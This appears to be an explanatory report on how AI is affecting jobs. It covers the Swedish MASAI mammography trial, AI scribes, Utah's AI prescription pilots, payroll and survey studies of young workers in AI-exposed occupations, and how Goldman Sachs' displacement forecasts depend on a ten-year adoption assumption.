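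Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and they can spend the time that software saves them on this work. They also have to check the software. A Stanford radiologist told Knowable Magazine that even a program that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI.

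### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of how much AI can reduce radiologists' reading comes from breast screening. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions while they read.

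Having one radiologist instead of two read most of the mammograms cut the number of readings by 44%. For every 1,000 women, double reading takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so one radiologist read about 880 of the mammograms and two read the other 120. Since a person still looked at every image, the cut could not have exceeded 50%.

The trial's first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later detection figures.

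| Outcome | Double reading | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first analysis | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Women called back for more tests, first analysis | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| False positives, first analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The first difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance, but the later 29% increase was significant. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because screening can pick up tumours that would never have caused harm. But most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was useful.

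A stricter test is how many women develop cancer between screenings, since some of those are cancers that the radiologists missed. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it did, but the 12% difference could have been due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

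Radiologist numbers did not fall along with the number of readings, mainly because screening programmes were already short of radiologists. Several countries struggle to maintain double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. Extending screening from ages 50–69 to 45–74 would add roughly half as many women again. With AI support, radiologists would still do about 16% fewer readings than before, so the expansion would take up only part of the work saved. The rest would have to go towards the existing shortage.

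The saving would also be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. American hospitals could save on that scale only if software read some mammograms without a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

### Notes written by AI

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Because the doctor stays responsible, clinics could adopt scribes without any change in licensing law. They also had a strong reason to do so, since 75% of clinicians in one survey cited by *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* blamed electronic records for some of their burnout.

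The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of surveyed physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were documenting care and summarising research. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that nearly 1,700 physicians responded in January and February. The average physician had 2.3 uses for AI, up from 1.1. The Census Bureau's figure for health care businesses is much lower, partly because the Bureau counts nursing homes and child care centres equally with large hospitals.

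AI scribes are popular but save doctors little time. In the largest randomised trial, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group. DAX Copilot users spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would save about 11 minutes with Nabla, too little for another appointment.

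Doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla cut note-writing time in them by roughly a third. Earlier studies found that heavy users saved the most time, but doctors who save the most time also have the most reason to keep using a scribe. Getting other doctors to use one more often might not save as much.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* gives a much higher estimate from simulated visits, in which documentation took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. In a 20-minute visit, that would cut documentation from about seven minutes to two. However, the visits were not significantly shorter. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that included 13 studies of scribes, reports a small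 average saving when the real-world studies are pooled, with a range from a large saving to a moderate increase.

The evidence on how doctors feel is better. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, DAX Copilot lowered scores on a 400-point workload scale by 39.9 points and Nabla lowered them by 31.7, and work exhaustion fell too. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study was not randomised, so it can't separate the scribe's effect from the novelty of a new tool or from other changes that month. According to the review's calculations, the effect on burnout in a new setting could plausibly be zero.

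Errors limit how much further the time can fall. Physicians in the trial reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. A note might, for instance, list a drug the patient said they had stopped taking. The next doctor may rely on that note, so someone has to read every draft, as lawyers have to check every citation.

### Prescriptions in Utah

American law generally limits prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state plans to gather data and eventually present it to legislators.

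The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Its AI can renew nearly 200 common medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. This is close to the refill task that Anthropic's researchers had not seen Claude do. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. The patient confirms their identity and uploads a photo of the prescription label or bottle. The system checks the details against a national pharmacy database, asks about medical history, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

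Utah waived the licence requirement, but patients harmed by the system can still sue. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the licensing authority will not act against the company, or against doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber on a renewal. Federal law still applies, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA.

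Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the programme because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now sends health proposals to independent clinicians and a working group from the board before approving them.

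In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, go further and use AI to issue new prescriptions. The system covers adults with acne that isn't severe. It uses photographs of the face and a set of medical questions to choose a treatment, and it can select only from approved treatments applied to the skin. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

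### How the stages set the pace

The Doctronic and Nolla pilots both reduce the physician's role in stages. For Nolla, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the pilot's end date as 5 October 2027. How long each stage lasts depends on how quickly patients sign up, and the table shows two hypothetical sign-up rates.

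| Stage | Physician's role | At 10 new patients a week | At 50 new patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–100 | Approves each prescription first | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Patients 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 40 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Patients after the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | 2 weeks | 42 weeks |

A better model would not shorten either of the first two stages. It also wouldn't save physicians much time until the third, because before then a physician has to review the AI's decisions. At ten patients a week, the pilot would reach the third stage only shortly before it ended.

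Doctronic's stages are longer, because a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would take 25 weeks for a class with ten requests a week. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%. About three months into the pilot, a clinician was still authorising every request, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. In July the company still expected full automation "soon", although more than eight months of its 12-month agreement had passed. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

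The number of patients in a pilot also limits what it can prove. If the chance of a serious error is *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/*n* when a pilot finds no serious errors. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, 1.2% after 250, and 0.6% after 500. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such patients. An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for an acne cream, where the harm is usually a rash, but not for a blood thinner.

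Even after a successful pilot, Utah's legislature would have to make the waiver permanent, and other states would have to decide for themselves. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The FDA could still require its own review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe. Two more Utah pilots, for prescription renewals and for pelvic floor exercises, had not started by early October.

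### Why doctors have kept their posts

Payment rules can protect a job even where software does the task well. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that used software instead would save the physician's salary but lose the fee. No such rule affects AI scribes, since the doctor still sees the patient, and Doctronic's patients pay the $4 themselves. This helps explain why these two newer uses could start without waiting for insurers.

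Liability works in a similar way. A radiologist answers for a missed tumour and a doctor for a signed note, so a hospital that removed either would have to find someone else to take on that responsibility. Doctronic has done so for renewals. In the AMA survey, clear liability rules were the regulatory change physicians most wanted in order to trust AI.

Much of medicine also requires someone to be physically present, for example to feel an abdomen, stitch a wound or insert a catheter. And most health systems, unlike a retailer's customer service department, have patients waiting who could fill any time that AI frees. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state of Utah, all but five of its counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

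But a shortage of doctors protects their jobs only up to a point. If a region has 80 doctors and needs 100, AI that cuts the work for each patient by 20% would fill the gap. A larger cut would leave the region needing fewer than 80 doctors, unless people sought more care. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, wants AI to take over many routine tasks, including ordering and analysing tests, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. If that happened, the shortage would no longer protect doctors' jobs.

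Medical transcriptionists had almost none of these protections. They type up the notes that doctors dictate, or correct drafts that speech-recognition software produces. They need no licence, never meet the patient and aren't responsible for the diagnosis, and insurers don't pay extra for a note that a person typed. Their numbers fell from about 95,000 in 2010 to about 45,000 in 2024, or roughly 5% a year, with most of the decline coming before ChatGPT was released. The jobs disappeared as speech recognition improved, hospitals sent typing abroad and doctors entered more notes themselves.

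Human scribes, who sit in on visits and write notes as the doctor talks, are in a similar position. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that a scribe programme at two emergency departments cut documentation time by 36%, much more than AI scribes did in the randomised trial. But human scribes have to be paid for every shift, so a cheaper AI scribe could replace them before it works as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further loss of only 2,200 transcriptionist jobs, or 4.9%, between 2024 and 2034. That is about a tenth of the earlier annual rate of loss, while AI scribes are spreading through the clinics that still employ transcriptionists.

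## What employment data show so far

Employment has grown in some of the four fields and shrunk in others, so testing exposure scores requires comparing many occupations. The simplest comparison uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' group of 18 exposed occupations, where employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while overall US employment grew 0.8%.

That difference depends heavily on one occupation. Employment fell 0.2% among about 10 million workers, a loss of about 20,000 jobs, but customer service representatives alone lost 130,180. The other 17 occupations must have gained about 110,000 jobs combined, or roughly 1.5%, which is faster than overall growth.

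Larger studies rank hundreds of occupations by exposure and follow them from before ChatGPT's release. So far they have found no widespread job losses, but their findings on young workers conflict.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. It follows firms that had ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

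The researchers used GPT-4's ratings to divide occupations into five groups by beta score, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Across all ages, employment rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in the other three groups has grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110, with November 2022 as 100). Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

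The shortfall grew to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and to 19% in the next 11 months. It widened no faster in those 11 months than before, although AI systems improved a great deal in that time. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, gave a headline figure of 13%, which isn't comparable with these figures because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

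### Developers and customer service representatives by age

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the researchers work, publishes monthly charts for single occupations. In the October 2026 update, they showed these changes since November 2022:

| Occupation | Exposure | Ages 22–25 | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Highest fifth | Large decline | Modest declines in the next-youngest groups, growth in the rest |
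| Customer service representatives | Highest fifth | Clear decline | Decline at 26–30, growth in the rest |
| Stock clerks | Second-lowest fifth | Similar to other ages | Little difference by age |
| Home health aides | Lowest two fifths | Larger gains than any other age group | Smaller gains |

Employment of older customer service representatives rose in this sample even though the national total has been falling. The sample leaves out firms that closed or stopped using ADP, and firms that survive tend to grow faster. So the differences between age groups are more informative than the growth rates.

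AI systems that answer simple questions by themselves probably take over many of the requests that new customer service agents used to handle, which could explain the decline among young workers. The AI assistant in Brynjolfsson's earlier study helped new agents most, but it only suggested replies to a person.

### Slower hiring and automated tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the share of young workers leaving their firms has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Hiring rates also fell, and they fell further for young workers in exposed occupations. Lower hiring therefore explains most of the employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and those in other jobs.

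A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of the people who fill them enter the labour market at 22 or later and need employers to be hiring then. But the researchers found a similar gap in occupations that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so a slowdown is less likely to explain all of it.

The kind of AI use also matters. The researchers used Anthropic's records of Claude use to compare automation, complementary use and total use in the same statistical model. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with automated use one standard deviation higher. This gap shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with growth about 2 points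 faster for workers aged 41 to 49.

One possible reason is that AI is good at reproducing what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate offers. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but that relationship disappears after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees.

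Base salaries have changed in much the same way in exposed and unexposed occupations, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

### How firm the 19% is

The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations using a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

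| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Leaving out either computer occupations or technology firms also makes little difference, so the over-hiring and tax changes that affected software companies can't explain the wider pattern.

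Education is a much bigger problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves the estimate only weakly significant. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If AI is replacing knowledge that people acquire at college, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. If the market for graduates has worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure includes losses that have nothing to do with AI. The data are of little use in deciding between these explanations because there are hardly any unexposed graduate jobs for comparison. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

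Exposed occupations were already falling behind before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, when many less exposed jobs couldn't move online, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020 it was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, since the decline continued for more than three years after that.

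Rising interest rates make it harder to tell how much of the early decline is due to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's review *What is really happening to jobs?* cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. An earlier update of the payroll study found that, with its broadest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. The 19% figure includes those declines because it is measured from November 2022.

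The sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and employment at its firms grew by 6.3%, twice as fast as on American payrolls as a whole. The researchers compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows the gap in growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Industries | ADP sample | Census survey |
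|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources match closely for the office industries where AI use is highest. They differ for schools, hospitals and government, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024. Across all industries, the Census gap could plausibly be zero. Some young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found AI-exposed jobs at smaller or newer firms, which ADP's sample largely misses.

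ADP also lacks a job title for about 30% of workers. The researchers filled many of the blanks from the same person's other records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with those additions and by 8% without them.

The decline in employment among exposed young workers was largest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and smallest where they use it least. Government payroll data, which cover industries but not occupations, show a broadly similar pattern by age. Young people's prospects in exposed office jobs have probably worsened, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to AI and whether the national decline is anywhere near 19%.

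### Studies that find less

Researchers at Anthropic looked at unemployment because it shows most directly whether people who want work can't find it. Using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, they compared workers in the quarter of occupations where observed AI exposure was highest to the 30% of workers who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more for the exposed group, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

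The method is estimated to detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would therefore show an effect like that of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double exposed workers' unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, but it could miss an increase of less than one point.

Their hiring result is closer to the payroll study's. About 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young workers' rate of starting exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to school.

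SIEPR compared unemployment using a different exposure index, the ability-based one by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. The job market appears to have weakened for everyone.

The Budget Lab at Yale looks more broadly at whether the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, is changing unusually fast. Its first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings, whose researchers worked on it, the mix had changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the speedup had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI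 Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's 2026 work still finds little relationship between exposure and total employment, even in a follow-up study that accounted for other differences between occupations.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have better information on who uses AI, because they surveyed Danish workers about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of their jobs and pay. The first version of their study, in 2025, covered about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. SIEPR reports that AI changed how these workers divided their time between tasks but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. The 2026 version finds weak employment among young workers in exposed occupations, as in the American payroll data, but the weakness is unrelated to whether their employer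 encourages the use of AI. That is hard to explain if AI is the cause, unless employers that don't encourage AI have also cut hiring in anticipation of it.

### Vacancies and job losses

Hartley and colleagues, who also ran one of the surveys of workers' AI use, presented a study of job postings and job losses at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July 2026. They followed 85 groups of occupations and estimated this equation:

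outcome = occupation effect + month effect + *b* × exposure × after ChatGPT

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and the month effect for changes that affected all of them at once. "After ChatGPT" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, so *b* measures how much more an outcome changed in exposed occupations. The researchers then converted exposure into the share of workers they expected to use AI.

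For every 10 points of expected AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% and the monthly chance of moving from a job into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that mass displacement had not happened, and their margins of error support that but don't rule out smaller effects. The increase in the monthly chance of unemployment could be as large as 0.37 points, about a third of the usual rate of 1.1%. An occupation with a beta score 0.5 higher than another's could have lost up to 13% of its postings relative to the other, close to the fall in young workers' hiring that Anthropic found.

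When Hartley and colleagues replaced the beta score with Anthropic's observed exposure, they did find a large and clearly significant effect, with postings falling by 11% for every 10 points of expected AI use. They give this result little weight because firms that already need to cut costs may be the quickest to use AI, so cost-cutting could explain both the AI use and the drop in postings. The beta score avoids this problem, but it also counts tasks for which nobody uses AI, which would make a real effect look smaller.

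### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the Yale and payroll figures comes from the small size of the affected group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford payroll sample when ChatGPT came out, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. These exposed young workers were therefore about 4% of all workers in the sample, and a 19% shortfall among them is less than 1% of total employment. That would barely show up in a study of all workers, so both sets of figures can be right.

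The household survey is also too small to follow young workers in single occupations. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and estimates for groups that small often swing by 20% or more from one month to the next. ADP's data cover far more young workers but aren't a representative sample. Larger government sources are reliable and have broad enough coverage, but they either come out late or don't record age and occupation together.

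Unemployment data also record no occupation for people looking for a first job, which helps explain why Anthropic's researchers found both flat unemployment and slower hiring for the same age group.

The job postings in Hartley and colleagues' study end in February 2025 and their data on job losses in November 2025, while the payroll records run to June 2026. Most of the coding agents that carried out the large software rewrites came after the postings data end, so the study tests the effects of much weaker AI.

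Comparisons of firms that use AI with firms that don't have not settled whether AI reduces employment. In one American study, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed. In another, based on clients of the expense management company Ramp, total employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms began paying for AI, mostly at the heaviest spenders. The two results are compatible, since a firm can expand while hiring fewer juniors. However, firms choose when to adopt AI, and growing firms can afford to spend more on it, so AI may not have caused the growth.

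### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies have attributed about 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. Even if all were in the United States, they would amount to about 0.13% of US jobs. Yet Hartley and colleagues found that in March 2026 the average American worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years.

The monthly figures are erratic. Companies attributed about 1,200 job cuts to AI in October 2026, while Salesforce alone had earlier reduced its support staff by about 4,000. One large employer's announcement can outweigh all the others in a month, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of either a slowdown or a surge.

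Counts of layoffs attributed to AI also depend on the reason a company chooses to give. Investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021. SIEPR notes that some of these layoffs seem to come from pandemic over-hiring, and others from a need to free up cash to invest in AI. Layoffs of the second kind happen because of AI, even though AI has not taken over the work.

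The count also leaves out jobs that disappear when employers stop replacing people who leave, as Salesforce did with its support engineers. In one survey, human resources executives said AI's effects were more visible in merged roles and unfilled posts than in layoffs. If the payroll study is right that employers are adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people, most of the jobs lost so far would not appear in layoff announcements.

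## Forecasts that spread job losses over ten years

Companies have attributed about 5,000 job cuts a month to AI. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect it to displace about 15 million American workers over ten years, an average of 125,000 a month. An estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections and a report by Senate staff also look ten years ahead. Ten years is an input to all four forecasts. Goldman's economists assumed that firms would need about that long to adopt AI, Acemoglu and the Bureau chose it as their horizon, and the Senate staff specified it in a question they asked a chatbot.

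### From a quarter of work hours to 9% of workers

Goldman economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of US work hours and forecast that it would raise labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, by 15% (Edwards 2026, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*). If AI took over the whole 25%, 75 hours of work would produce what 100 hours produce now, a productivity gain of 33%. With a 15% gain, the same output would take 87 hours. The forecast therefore assumes, in effect, that firms save about half of the hours that AI could save them.

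To get from productivity to jobs, Briggs used history instead of task ratings. He looked at how many workers lost their jobs when earlier technologies raised productivity. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), his method assumes that each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth adds 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to the job destruction rate over the following two years. For a 15% gain:

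15 × 0.5 = 7.5% of workers

15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers

Nine percent is about 15 million people, the figure Briggs gave in June 2026 on the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*. The low end of the range would be 12.5 million. By October he was writing "up to 9%", according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Forecasting from past job losses has an advantage over adding up task scores, because those losses already reflect slow adoption, extra demand and workers who moved to other tasks. But the method works only if AI displaces as many workers for each 1% gain in productivity as earlier technologies did. AI would displace more if it took over whole jobs, and fewer if it mostly helped people do them. In 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that AI could displace 3% to 14% of workers, depending on the assumptions.

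Goldman also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including photo processors, typists, telephone operators and travel agents. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a summary by 赵, reports that employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the technology arrived, and that photo processors lost nearly 60% of their jobs. Goldman treats the group's losses as close to an upper limit for the occupations most exposed to AI. The average loss works out to about 5.6% a year, only slightly faster than the 4.8% fall in the number of US customer service representatives in the year to May 2025.

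In the 25 occupations, most of the decline came from people leaving or losing their jobs. The yearly separation rate rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Goldman concludes that layoffs are the best early sign of AI's effects. So far, however, generative AI has coincided with the opposite pattern among young Americans in exposed jobs. Employers are hiring fewer of them, and fewer of them are leaving. Generative AI may affect jobs differently from earlier technologies, or the layoffs may not have started yet.

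Goldman's economists expect the layoffs to come later. In their outlook for 2027, hiring and layoffs both stay low for another year before AI has a larger effect (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Briggs thinks the timing will depend on the next recession.

### Why 6–7% became 9%

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers. Its estimate was the same in January 2026 but had risen to about 9% by June. Goldman assumed a 15% productivity gain throughout, so the increase doesn't mean that it came to expect more from AI.

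Briggs had switched from counting the stock of unemployed people to counting the flow of workers out of their jobs. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs to new software. Of these, 30 find other work within weeks, 10 retire, and 60 are looking for work when the government takes its survey. A count of the unemployed would include only those 60.

The October version also estimates that slower hiring will reduce employment by a further 3%. The estimate uses the same kind of historical relationship, in which each 1% of productivity growth lowers the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. Three percent of the workforce is about 5 million people. The 15 million displaced workers do not include them, because they never had the jobs.

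Briggs expects displaced workers to find other jobs and employment to recover eventually. In June he described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", and in October as workers displaced during the transition. The figure is an estimate of how many people will have to change jobs.

Much of this displacement depends on uses of AI that were not yet common when Goldman made its first estimate. In 2025 Briggs and Dong calculated that spreading existing uses across the whole economy would put 2.5% of US jobs at risk, rather than 6% to 7%.

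### How the ten years keep unemployment low

The 9% would be the same over any period, because neither the 15% productivity gain nor the historical relationship depends on when firms adopt AI. The decade comes from Briggs's separate base-case assumption that firms will take about ten years to adopt AI widely, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026).

The ten-year assumption determines how many people are out of work at the same time. In Goldman's historical data, each 1% of productivity growth from new technology raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect fades after about two years. If the whole 15% productivity gain arrived in a single year, unemployment would rise by 4.5 points, using the lower figure. Spread over ten years, the gain is 1.5% a year, which adds about 0.45 points each year while the earlier increases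 fade. In January 2026, Goldman forecast a peak increase of about 0.6 points, or 1 million more people unemployed.

The table shows the newer figure of 15 million displaced workers at different speeds of displacement. The calculation is based on each displaced worker taking a year to find another job, so the number out of work equals the number displaced in the past year. The last column uses a workforce of about 167 million, calculated from 15 million being 9% of the workforce.

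| Time taken to displace 15 million workers | Workers displaced per month | Out of work at once | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 125,000 | 1.5 million | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 250,000 | 3 million | 1.8 points |
| 3 years | 417,000 | 5 million | 3.0 points |
| 2 years | 625,000 | 7.5 million | 4.5 points |

The first row is consistent with Briggs's statement that unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point if most workers found a job within a year. The figures in the other rows are probably too low, because people take longer to find work when millions of others are looking.

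Goldman has also published faster scenarios, based on the earlier 6% to 7% figure. Faster, Please!'s *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) reports that the peak rise in unemployment doubles to about 1.2 points if firms adopt AI faster or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did. If both happen, it reaches 2.4 points, or about 4 million people. Reassuring unemployment forecasts therefore depend mostly on the length of the transition, the part of the calculation with the least evidence.

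### 125,000 a month against 11,000

Fifteen million workers over ten years is 125,000 a month. Goldman's estimates of AI's current effect are about a tenth of that. In April 2026 its economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). By June the bank's estimate was about 11,000.

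The comparison is misleading because 125,000 is a gross figure and 11,000 is a net one. If a bank uses AI to cut 100 call-centre jobs and a software company that sells AI hires 60 people, the gross loss is 100 jobs and the net loss is 40. Goldman's 15 million is a gross figure, like the 100, because it includes people who soon find other work.

Peng's gross estimate is a better match for the forecasts. She found that AI had replaced workers in about 25,000 jobs a month, while AI use that complements workers had added about 9,000. The forecast average is five times the gross figure and 11 times the net figure.

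Even the 25,000 is an estimate of how much AI lowered employment, not a count of displaced workers. Peng produced it with a regression, after combining AI exposure scores with an index, developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI complements each occupation. The estimate includes people whom employers never hired, who are not part of the 15 million. It leaves out workers who lost a job at one firm and took the same job at another, who are part of the 15 million. Any errors in the exposure scores carry over into the estimate.

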